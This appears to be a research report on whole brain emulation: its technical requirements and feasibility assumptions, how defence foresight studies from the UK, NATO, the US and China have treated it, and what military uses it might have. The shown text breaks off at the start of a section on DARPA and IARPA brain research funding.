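# Whole brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence: how defence foresight has framed it and whether it is feasible

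## What whole brain emulation is and what it requires

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the current name in 2000.

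A working copy of a human brain would have human abilities even if no one understood how it produced them, which makes emulation a possible route to machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it as an alternative pathway to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Progress on this pathway does not depend on advances in machine learning.

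### Neurons, synapses and the size of brains

Brains process information mainly with neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A neuron collects signals on branches called dendrites. If these signals push its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). One neuron can have thousands of synapses, so whether it fires depends on the recent activity of many other neurons.

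Synapses change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within a fraction of a second and others last for hours or much longer. Over months, neurons also grow and retract whole branches. Long-term memory appears to depend largely on such changes, so an emulation with frozen synapses might keep old habits but could not learn anything new.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole groups of neurons respond, affecting mood, learning and perception. Some drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them, so a wiring map does not show their effects directly. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected biologists to find more.

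The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly brain contains 139,255, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The fly's brain also has on the order of 100 million synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* notes that this is enough for the fly to see, smell, walk, fly, navigate over distances and form long-term memories. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons uses figures of about 70 million neurons for a mouse and about 86 billion for a human. Goriely (2024) disputes the human figure in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, arguing that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The dispute hardly matters for feasibility, since even the low end is more than 800 times the mouse's count.

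In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Koene preferred the fly to the worm as a starting point, even though the worm's nervous system is smaller. He called the worm an oddity, saying that its neurons communicate without spikes and that each does such a distinct job that the animal is more like 302 separate brain regions than a miniature human brain.

### Emulation and simulation

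The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can mimic another machine well enough to run that machine's software. Sandberg and Bostrom carry the idea over to brains. A simulation, in their terms, mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let the original system have a state x(t) that changes under a rule f when inputs I arrive, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

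x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as the original's f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the two systems have the same inner workings, not because G was chosen to make them match.

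No digital brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

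Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction between emulation and simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They call a model an emulation if it matches the target's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

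The phrase "at a chosen level" is vague, and a model can qualify as an emulation while being a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate whether a model qualifies from how faithfully it matches the animal. To qualify as what they call a minimal brain emulation, a model must meet minimum requirements on seven dimensions: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail of each neuron, neuromodulation, and time resolution. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. Schons, who led the project, lists fewer necessary parts: the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. He knows of no existing model that has all of them.

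Even specialists use the term "brain simulation" inconsistently. In his essay, Schons says that language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, quotes him calling them brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce some human behaviour. His underlying point is the same in both places. Neuroscientists often use "brain simulation" for any computer model of brain activity, including models with random wiring that copy no particular brain.

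### Neighbouring technologies

Policy texts often run emulation together with neuromorphic computing, brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired AI. None of these copies a brain.

Neuromorphic computing uses hardware that borrows features of neurons, usually to save energy. Carver Mead introduced the term in 1990, according to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, and the largest systems, such as SpiNNaker2, have up to 10 million hardware "neurons". Engineers decide how to connect them. An emulation might run on such a machine or on ordinary processors. Better neuromorphic chips could therefore make an emulation cheaper to run, but they would not supply the data about the brain being emulated.

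A brain-computer interface passes signals between a living brain and a machine. It overlaps with emulation mostly in its instruments, since electrodes developed for patients can also collect the recordings that modellers need. Ted Berger's experimental hippocampal prosthesis is closer to emulation. It uses a mathematical function fitted to the signals that enter and leave part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so that a device can do the tissue's job. Koene regards this as proof of principle for treating a whole brain as many small black boxes and modelling each one. By the roadmap's definition, a function fitted to a region's inputs and outputs only simulates that region. But if the boxes are small enough, the causal structure between them matches the brain's, and the assembled model starts to count as an emulation.

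Brain-inspired AI takes general ideas from neuroscience, such as networks of simple connected units, and leaves the rest to engineers and training data. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Emulation would be more like copying a bird, which might not require a theory of flight. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state, but could succeed without learning why circuits are organised as they are. They concede that builders would need some understanding of brain function to tell which data matter and whether the emulation works.

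### The three capabilities

The 2008 roadmap divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Nearly all the data would come from dead tissue. Koene, who attended the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, later complained that it dealt almost exclusively with structure and passed over the problem of finding out what an unknown component does. Zanichelli and colleagues address that problem by including recording the brain's activity as one of three capabilities, alongside mapping its structure and running a model that has a body.

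When sugar touches a hungry fruit fly's taste organs, the fly extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and drinks. In this feeding reflex, taste neurons excite intermediate neurons, which excite motor neurons, which move the muscles.

To map a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons contact which others and through how many synapses. A connectome rules out most conceivable circuits, but electron microscopy reveals little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine what a synapse does. In a hypothetical case, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis receives 40 synapses from cell A and 10 from cell B. Cell A's synapses could help extend the proboscis or, if A is inhibitory, keep it retracted.

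Recording requires a living fly. Researchers insert electrodes or make active neurons glow under a microscope, offer sugar at several concentrations, and measure how fast the cells fire. Modellers then adjust the strengths of the digital synapses until the digital cells fire at similar rates, and check the fit against recordings they held back. These recordings may still not be enough. If neurons A and B always fire together, many different pairs of synapse strengths will fit the recordings equally well. Researchers can distinguish between these pairs by silencing A alone, for instance with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

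The remaining capability is to run the model in a body. To feed, a simulated fly needs more than motor neurons that fire at the correct rate. Its proboscis has to extend and reach the drop, the contact has to change the incoming sugar signal, and internal signals have to weaken the response as the fly fills up. Errors that look harmless in a single pass through the circuit can build up when each output affects the next input. Schons describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that covers the part of this process between sensing and movement. The group fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a complete fly wiring map, and the resulting activity matched real flies reasonably well. Most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model did not learn.

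The body matters more for a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom envisage linking the brain model to a robot or to a simulated body in a virtual environment. They note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days, so a brain model without input would probably not stay normal for long. The spinal cord also stores learned control of the body, so an emulation without its own cord might spend months of subjective time effectively paralysed while it adapted to a generic one. Including the cord would add very little to the scan, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

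### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that could disprove them. Their list is long, but three assumptions matter most.

The first is that brain function is computable, meaning that an ordinary digital computer could in principle calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour. A clear example of a human mental ability that no such computer could reproduce would refute this. If emulations kept failing and nobody could find another explanation, that would be weaker evidence against it. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has claimed that the brain is incomputable because its most important features arise from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene replied that Nicolelis offered no evidence,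 and that brains use redundant groups of neurons and bursts of spikes to make their own signals more reliable. Koene's position is stronger, because computers routinely calculate nonlinear interactions, as in weather models, and the softer standard of emulation already allows for unpredictability over long periods.

The roadmap answers the related doubt that brains are analogue and computers digital by calculating how much precision an emulation would need. Storing a continuous signal with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or roughly six decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue typically show fluctuations of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about 100 to 1 at best, or 40 decibels. Seven bits are enough to match that, and more would mostly record noise. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the brain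 is a quantum computer. If it were, the problem would be more serious, because that would rule out the scanning methods now in view.

Emulation also assumes that a brain can be modelled at some level of detail by averaging over everything finer, a property physicists call scale separation. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* illustrates it with a Nintendo emulator, which has to reproduce the console's bitwise operations but can ignore the quality of the silicon. Turbulent fluids lack this property because small eddies keep altering large ones, so no coarse description predicts the flow. Brains might lack it too. Experimenters have shifted an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that small events can have large effects. This is evidence against averaging over neurons, but it leaves open whether modellers can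 average over the molecules inside them.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a proof that brains have no such level would show that emulation is infeasible. Brains probably do have one, because a model of every atom would presumably suffice, but the coarsest sufficient level could easily be too fine for any practical scanner or computer. Researchers can look for that level by modelling a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and checking at which level the model stops behaving like the tissue. Nobody has settled which level is sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues list proteins, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), neuromodulators and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) among the features whose importance remains poorly understood.

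The last of the three assumptions is that researchers can measure the brain at the level that matters. The roadmap proposes testing this by scanning a system whose function is already known, trying to deduce the function from the scan alone, and checking the answer. The assumption would fail for the usable methods if synapses that looked identical under all of them acted differently in ways that changed behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation calls the step from a wiring map to a working model the "functionalization problem" and considers it the primary challenge today. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe inferring function from structure as unsolved. This assumption has the weakest support of the three, and every extra level of detail an emulation needs makes it harder to satisfy.

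A scan of dead tissue loses whatever brain activity was under way, but this is probably a minor problem. People have recovered from cold-water near-drowning with their identity intact after their brain activity stopped, so the likely result is amnesia for the last moments before the scan.

### Three kinds of success

The amount of detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements from a parts list of the brain up to the survival of a person, and three of their criteria matter most here.

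A generic working brain would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species, without resembling any particular individual. Machine intelligence requires only this. It is also the least demanding target, because researchers could combine measurements from many brains and fill gaps with typical values. A generic human brain could learn a language or a profession, but it might need years to do so.

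A copy of one individual would keep most of that person's memories and skills, and its activity would be more like the original brain's than like any other's. For an animal, the roadmap's test is whether someone who knew the animal could recognise it. A copy of a person could start work already educated, which is a reason to want one even if nobody cares about the person. But typical values no longer help, because the scan has to capture what distinguishes one brain from another.

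A conscious emulation would have experiences of its own, but no behavioural test would obviously establish that it had them. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that replacing a person's neurons one at a time with digital chips would leave experience unchanged. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be closer to a duplicate of it than the electronics Chalmers imagines. John Searle holds that a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, which running a program does not provide. Both the 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report leave consciousness out of their technical analysis, although what people would owe an emulation depends heavily on whether it is conscious.

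Whether the copy would be the same person is a further question, and asking the copy would not answer it. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. A faithful emulation of a sceptic would likewise keep expressing doubt.

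## What defence foresight documents say about copying the brain

Defence ministries, alliances and intelligence agencies regularly carry out foresight studies of how technology may change over the next 20 to 30 years. These studies often discuss machines that could match human intelligence, and devices that could link a soldier's brain to a computer, but neither requires a copy of a brain. The official statement closest to the idea of copying a brain is probably one sentence in a British study of 2007, which describes "the replication of genuine intelligence" as possible before 2035 and gives no method. A foundation in Dubai has discussed whole brain emulation by name, though for civil rather than military purposes.

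### How ministries study the future

Armed forces look far ahead because their equipment lasts a long time. The UK Ministry of Defence explained in *Strategic Trends* (2007) that a weapon system can take more than 15 years to design and buy, and may then stay in service for 20 to 30 years, occasionally 50. The people ordering it therefore need some idea of what the world will be like when a later generation uses it.

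In Britain, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre does this work. Norman (2023), in *Global Strategic Trends Programme*, describes it as the Ministry of Defence's "impartial think-tank" and counts 70 staff, 37 of them military. RAND, an American research organisation that has worked for the centre, says the ministry renamed it Defence Futures in July 2024. The centre started its trends programme in 2001 and published the first edition of its trends report in 2003. The third edition, from January 2007, covers the period to 2036. Later editions extend to 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2055, and the newest is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024).

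The 2014 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* takes trends, such as the growth of the world's population, and projects them forward 30 years. It works out what might follow and combines the results into several scenarios for 2045, which policymakers can use to test a plan. It also describes "shocks", unlikely events with large effects, as a reminder that trends can change abruptly.

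Much of the centre's material comes from outside. For the 2018 edition, the team drew on other government departments, industry, academia and partner nations' horizon scanners, who search systematically for early signs of change, according to the Government Office for Science's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018). Experts then sort such signs in workshops, as they did in the European Defence Agency's *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise’21*. At the first of three events, participants collected as wide a range of ideas as they could. At the other two, they narrowed these down to technology trends, potentially disruptive technologies and "weak signals", which are early and ambiguous hints that something may be changing.

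NATO uses similar methods on a larger scale. For *Science & Technology Trends*, which covers 2020 to 2040, its researchers reviewed existing foresight studies, held multinational workshops and kept watch on new technology. The next report, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, draws on a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. Other groups have used looser methods. Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, has worked with science fiction writers to stimulate its thinking. Team Future Storm, an American group whose report on joining humans and machines appears on a US Department of Defense website, asked ChatGPT and other AI tools questions and then checked the answers.

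### What this evidence can show

Horizon scanning and workshops are good for finding developments that a ministry might otherwise miss, but much weaker at establishing whether a technology will work. The feasibility of emulation depends on whether a brain scan can capture what each synapse does, and whether a model built from the scan behaves like the animal. A panel could rate emulation as important without considering either question.

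Most defence foresight documents focus on the consequences of technologies rather than their feasibility. NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025-2045*, for example, aims to build understanding of how science and technology affect the alliance's political options, capabilities and operations. The consequences of emulation might be enormous even if the chance of achieving it were tiny.

In a 2020 exercise on brain-computer interfaces, RAND asked military and technical specialists which of seven kinds of interface would be most useful in two tasks, clearing insurgents from a building and evacuating wounded soldiers. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, a later academic critique, objects that the respondents never compared the interfaces with existing equipment that might do the same jobs, and says that "Usefulness is not necessity." Usefulness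 doesn't establish feasibility either, because experts can rank devices by usefulness even if nobody will ever build some of them.

Agreement between documents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on one another. British documents use horizon scanning by partner nations, and NATO documents review national studies. The British study of 2007 took a figure on renewable energy from a 2004 report by the US National Intelligence Council. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 note on human-machine teaming takes its context from the 2014 trends edition, and the ministry's *Future Operating Environments 2040* builds on the 2024 edition. If the same claim about the brain appeared in five of these documents, all five might have taken it from one workshop, so it is more useful to count independent origins than documents.

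The studies also have limited official status. Both the 2007 and 2014 editions carry a notice that their findings do not represent the position of the government or the ministry. This is deliberate, as the centre argued in 2007 that distance from everyday decisions protected its work from lobbying and fashionable ideas. The studies still have influence. When the 2014 edition appeared, the minister Andrew Murrison said in a UK Ministry of Defence announcement that earlier editions had informed national security strategy. A claim in a trends study is therefore good evidence that a small official team thought planners should consider something, but poor evidence that the ministry believed it or intended to act on it.

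American practice is similar. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US government, has published a *Global Trends* report every four years since 1997. In *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the council says it wants to help readers prepare for a range of futures, not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040.

Foresight authors usually express likelihood in words, and in 2007 the British team attached numbers to theirs:

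| Wording | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| will | over 95% | near certainty |
| likely, probably | over 60% | high |
| may, possibly | over 10% | low to medium |
| unlikely, improbable | under 10% | low |

In 2014 the team dropped the numbers, arguing that they could be "misleading and simplistic" when so much is uncertain. It described much of the content as extrapolation plus a degree of imagination. But it kept using words such as "likely" and "possible", so readers of the later edition have to guess how strong each claim is.

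Nobody can refute a single forecast of "over 10%", because an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen. But the 2007 study contains more than 500 outcomes, so a reader could check whether at least 60% of those labelled "likely" came true. That would measure the judgement of the team as a whole. It would be little help in assessing a single claim about the brain, which might have come from anyone on the team, however well or badly informed.

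### "The replication of genuine intelligence"

In 2007 the UK Ministry of Defence listed six fields in which science might bring breakthroughs. One was cognitive science, which it covered in three sentences. The ministry considered the field's route to practical use less clear than nanotechnology's or biotechnology's, but expected researchers to get better at mapping cognitive processes. It said that "soft" AI was already well established in networks that diagnose and reconfigure themselves, and that "Mapping of human brain functions and the replication of genuine intelligence" was possible before 2035.

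This could describe emulation, in which someone maps a brain and then uses the map to reproduce its intelligence. The singular verb in the original ("is possible") fits that reading because it implies that the mapping and the replication are one achievement, though the verb may just be careless grammar.

Other readings fit at least as well. A map of brain functions, which shows which regions take part in seeing, speaking or planning, is far coarser than a connectome, and nobody could build an emulation from it alone. The passage may also describe two separate developments in the same field. In that case, engineers might replicate "genuine intelligence" without copying the brain, and the phrase would mean roughly what people now call AGI.

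A passage on armed robots elsewhere in the study supports this broader meaning. It predicts that "the effective replication of human judgement processes" will let machines use lethal force without human intervention. A targeting system can imitate a soldier's judgement without containing a model of a soldier's brain. "Replication" here seems to mean getting the same result, which Sandberg and Bostrom would call simulation.

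The likelihood is also vague. The table of probabilities lists "possibly" but not "possible". If the two mean the same, the forecast puts the chance above 10%, with low to medium confidence. The chance is presumably no higher than 60%, since the table's term for that would be "likely". A forecast somewhere between 10% and 60% is a reason to monitor a technology, but a large programme would be hard to justify on that basis.

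The study cites no source for the claim. Neighbouring paragraphs cite *The Economist* on biotechnology, the National Intelligence Council on energy and a named government scientist on networks, but the paragraph on cognitive science has no footnote. A specialist may have supplied the idea, since the study's team consulted widely and thanked its contributors by name. The Oxford roadmap for emulation cannot have been the source, because it was published in 2008 and the study appeared in January 2007.

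The team itself warned against this sort of forecast, calling detailed predictions of technological breakthroughs "difficult and foolish, outside the realms of science fiction". Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who directed the centre, conceded that his team might have overestimated short-term change and underestimated long-term change. The study also raises the possibility of a technology ceiling that nobody could pass without a series of linked breakthroughs in fields that now seem unrelated. Emulation could plausibly face such a ceiling, because it needs advances in microscopy, physiology and computing, and success in one would not make up for failure in another.

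The sentence therefore adds almost nothing to the technical case for emulation, but it shows that by 2007 an official British team was prepared to place human-level machine intelligence within the period it was planning for.

### Human-level AI without a route

Official writing on human-level AI has since become more careful. In May 2018 the centre published the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a note on how people, robots and AI should work together. The note has a higher standing than a trends study because the ministry issued it at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff to guide the development of future forces.

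The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that does everything a human brain can do, equally well, but does not cover it. The note looks ahead to 2035, but only for as long as AI remains narrow, meaning that each system handles particular kinds of task. It states that its assumptions and deductions will no longer be valid "when, or if" AGI comes near.

Their argument does depend on that condition. They expect military advantage to come from combining human and machine strengths, so that each covers the other's weaknesses. If a machine could do everything a brain can do, that argument would no longer hold, whether the machine was an emulation or built from scratch. Planners would need a different reason to keep a person in the team, which they might find in law or accountability.

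The definition mentions the human brain as a measure of performance, not as something to copy. In the document, AI depends on computing hardware, advanced algorithms, and enough good data, supported by skilled people and investment. These are requirements for AI built from scratch, and an emulation would also need measurements of real brains.

A working emulation of a generic human brain would almost automatically meet the note's main definition of AGI. It is less clear whether it would meet the stricter version in a footnote, which says AGI can apply its intelligence to any problem "without modification". People learn new skills partly by changing their synapses, and a faithful emulation would do the same. If that counts as modification, neither the emulation nor the original human would qualify. But "modification" probably means engineers rebuilding a program for each new task, in which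 case ordinary learning would be allowed.

The National Intelligence Council also defines AGI without specifying how it would be built. *Structural Forces*, a chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, describes AGI as a future system that "may match or exceed" a person's understanding and capacity to learn. The council was far more confident about AI in general, writing that by 2040 AI applications "will" benefit almost every aspect of life, including health care, transport and education. In the chapter's PDF edition, it explains that technological trends are hard to assess partly because their timelines remain uncertain.

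Other foresight claims about AI are broader still. The 2018 British trends edition, as quoted in City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security*, predicts that automation will disrupt jobs and warns that rogue actors could misuse AI. The Alphen Group's *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (2023) describes the core message of NATO's 2023 report as a shift towards military technology that is more intelligent, interconnected, decentralised and digital. These developments could all happen without brain emulation, and even successful emulation might not contribute to them.

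The omission of emulation matters if a government wants early warning. The 2018 note forecast that the best AI would come from commercial firms, which were already outspending states, so an analyst who followed its reasoning would watch technology companies, computing capacity and the movement of skilled staff. An analyst who watched only these could miss progress towards emulation, such as a complete wiring map of a larger animal's brain, or a model that predicted how a living brain would respond to a new stimulus.

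### Linking brains to machines

Brain-computer interfaces appear far more often in military writing than brain emulation does. The table below lists some of the claims about them. *The DCDC Global Strategic Trends Programme 2007-2036* (2008), a blog post, quotes the British claim from 2007. IBTimes UK reports the 2014 claim, and *Robot soldiers and ‘enhanced’ humans will fight future wars, defence experts say* (Gabbatiss, 2018) reports the 2018 claim. The other three come from *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an academic paper on the ethics of letting soldiers control drones by thought.

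| Year | Author | Time given | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | UK Ministry of Defence | by 2035 | an information chip wired directly to the brain | "could" |
| 2012 | Royal Society working group | none | operating robots or unmanned vehicles in hostile territory | potential application |
| 2014 | UK Ministry of Defence | by 2045 | more sophisticated mind-controlled machinery; brain-to-brain communication | "likely"; "possible" |
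| 2018 | UK Ministry of Defence | to 2050 | soldiers with physical and cognitive prostheses | "could" |
| 2019 | US Army, *Cyborg Soldier 2050* | "relatively near future" | soldiers controlling drones directly | "will" |
| 2020 | RAND | "future battlefield" | thoughts passed to AI software to control several platforms at once | "could" |

The words in the last column do not share a common scale. On the British scale of 2007, "will" means a probability above 95%, but the US Army document that uses the word was not following that scale. The British team seems to have considered its brain chip unlikely. Its study lists "Broadcasts to the Brain" among the strategic shocks, a category for events that are typically very unlikely or extremely rare. Nanowerk's *UK military think tank provides a grim vision of the future* (2007), drawing on coverage in the *Guardian*, made the chip sound more certain,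 reporting that the next 30 years "will bring us" information chips implanted in the brain.

Official interest in these devices has continued. *Loyal Wingmen* cites a joint study by the British centre and the German armed forces' planning office as an example, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* still lists *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* among the foresight team's publications. The devices are attractive because they might let one person control several machines faster than with a keyboard or joystick. *Loyal Wingmen* expresses doubt that such predictions will come true soon, or at all.

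Even if every claim in the table came true, nobody would have a copy of a brain. Steering a drone by thought requires only a small part of the soldier's brain activity, enough to indicate where the drone should go. Better electrodes would give modellers better recordings, but they wouldn't map the brain's wiring.

### Chinese military interest in the brain

Chinese military authors link brain science and AI more closely. *Military Brain Science* (Jin, Hou and Wang, 2018) proposes a new field with nine parts, including understanding, repairing, enhancing, "simulating" and "arming" the brain. "Simulating the brain" does not necessarily mean emulation, because even specialists use the phrase loosely. The article, published in a traumatology journal, is its authors' own proposal and does not show that the Chinese armed forces have adopted the scheme.

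American analysts do see a wider military interest. The US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2020) published an assessment that China was ready to look for ways to combine brain science, AI and biotechnology. RAND (2023) studied Chinese work on psychological warfare and found that the Chinese armed forces hoped to combine big data with techniques such as brain imaging to build cognitive models. These models represent how a person perceives a situation and reaches a decision. Chinese researchers hoped the models might help them understand enemy leaders, or even predict their decisions.

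This is about as close as military planners have come to wanting a particular person's mind on a computer, but the result would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, rather than an emulation. Analysts could build a cognitive model from a leader's speeches, past decisions and known habits, and general findings about the brain.

RAND doubted that most of the psychological techniques it examined would fundamentally change Chinese strategy or matter greatly to the United States. Its main worry was that Chinese leaders might become convinced they could predict or steer an opponent's decisions, and so take dangerous risks even if the technique did not work. A government that trusted a poor emulation too much would face the same danger.

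### A civil study that names emulation

The Dubai Future Foundation's *Prepare to Upload* (2023) discusses whole brain emulation directly. The foundation suggests that people could use it during their lives to store and revisit memories, and that societies could use it to preserve skills and critical knowledge for later generations. It also expects gains in creativity and productivity from pooling the brainpower of many people. It considers the date uncertain, noting that some scientists have suggested 2045 and that progress in brain-computer interfaces and advanced intelligence might bring uploading sooner.

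Backing up memories throughout life would require a completely different kind of scanner, because the methods that researchers use to map the brain's wiring work only on dead tissue. The foundation also treats interfaces as a short cut to emulation, but while an interface might record some of a brain's activity, a memory that the person is not recalling may leave no trace in the recording.

*Prepare to Upload* is evidence that government-backed foresight has discussed emulation by name, but not that defence planners expect it. The 2045 date is no more credible than the unnamed scientists who proposed it.

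### Would emulation give a military advantage?

An emulation would be software, so people could copy it, run it on faster hardware or steal it. Each possibility suggests a military use or danger. Defence authors have described problems that emulation might solve or worsen, but they were writing about ordinary AI, recruitment and espionage.

A government with one good emulation of a cryptographer could run a thousand copies. This would ease a shortage of skilled people that *Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2018 note from the UK Ministry of Defence, calls the major strategic issue for everyone developing AI. Technology firms were buying whole companies to obtain their staff, paying an average of 5 to 10 million dollars per expert. *Human-Machine Teaming* also suggests that a small, advanced state such as Singapore could gain military power far beyond the size of its population if it had enough programmers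 and the industry to support them. If experts could be copied, such a state would need far fewer people.

The note does not draw this conclusion, and instead calls for more investment in education, better ways to reach outside experts, and enough knowledge inside the ministry to buy AI intelligently. Copying an expert would also require more than machine intelligence in general does. A generic emulated brain would know no cryptography, so builders who wanted to skip the teaching would have to copy one particular trained person, which is harder.

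A thousand copies would also be less useful than a thousand different experts. They would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so if the original had misread some intelligence, most of the copies would probably misread it too. They would be better suited to work that can be divided, such as searching a large archive, than to checking one another's judgement. The ministry would need a computer for every copy running at the same time, so whether copying solved the shortage would depend on the cost of hardware.

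Military planners often describe a decision as a loop in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. The 2018 note has a chapter on how AI and robots might affect each stage, and it describes a faster tempo as a hoped-for benefit. A staff of brain emulations running at 100 times human speed could compare many plans in the time a human staff takes to read the first report.

The benefit would be smaller than the raw speed suggests. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the loop, and emulation speeds up only that part by a factor s, the whole loop speeds up by

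1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a headquarters takes 24 hours from a first report to an action in the field. The staff's thinking takes 12 of those hours, and reconnaissance, communication and moving troops take the other 12. If the staff thinks 100 times faster (s = 100), the thinking takes about seven minutes and the whole loop a little over 12 hours, so the headquarters acts almost twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could only double its speed. The gain would be much greater in work such as cyber operations, where most of the action also happens on computers.

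All this assumes that the emulation runs faster than a brain, but a working emulation could run at the same speed or far more slowly, depending on the computer and the level of detail. A ministry that only wanted quicker decisions would also have little reason to choose emulation. In 2007 the British team expected revolutionary progress from decision-support tools that combined cognitive science with information technology, which don't require scanning a brain.

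Anyone who stole a faithful emulation of an intelligence officer would have the officer's memories as well as skills. The thief could question the copy, reset it and try a different approach, and the copy would not remember the earlier attempt. An interrogator cannot do this with a captured officer, who can hold out or lie and remembers the earlier questions.

Defence authors have good reason to expect that somebody would try to steal an emulated officer. In 2007 the British team predicted widespread industrial espionage and repeated leaks of advanced technology. The 2018 note predicted that states and firms would guard their best AI as closely as they guard cryptographic algorithms. The Dubai Future Foundation noted that emulation could expose large amounts of personal information and that the law would have to adapt. None of these statements is about stealing an emulated officer, but an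 emulation would be a valuable and unusually sensitive file.

The danger arises only if a government has made such a file. A generic brain assembled from many donors would not hold any one officer's secrets, so a ministry that needed only machine intelligence could avoid the risk by not copying anyone who knew secrets.

A stolen or captured scan would be less useful for predicting what an enemy leader will do. The scanning methods now being considered would require the leader to be dead, and so no longer making decisions. Even if the scan were harmless, the emulation would show only what the leader might have done, and its experiences would soon differ from the leader's. Analysts could run it many times and count how often it chose war. This might give them a reasonable estimate of the leader's inclinations on the day of the scan, but they would still have to guess what the leader had learned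 since.

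## Brain research funded by defence and intelligence agencies

Two American research agencies have paid for large projects based on how the brain works. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Department of Defense, wanted computer chips that use as little power as nerve tissue does. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, wanted software that recognises patterns as well as people do. Both projects produced tools that could help build a brain emulation, but neither aimed to build one.

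### What spending can show

What an agency funds is better evidence of what it wants than a sentence in a trends study, because money spent on one project cannot be spent on others. However, a DARPA grant is weak evidence that something is feasible, because DARPA funds many projects that it thinks are worth trying but that may well fail.

The public record is also incomplete. DARPA's *DoD FY2013 Budget Estimate* (2012) is marked "UNCLASSIFIED", so a secret project would not appear in it.

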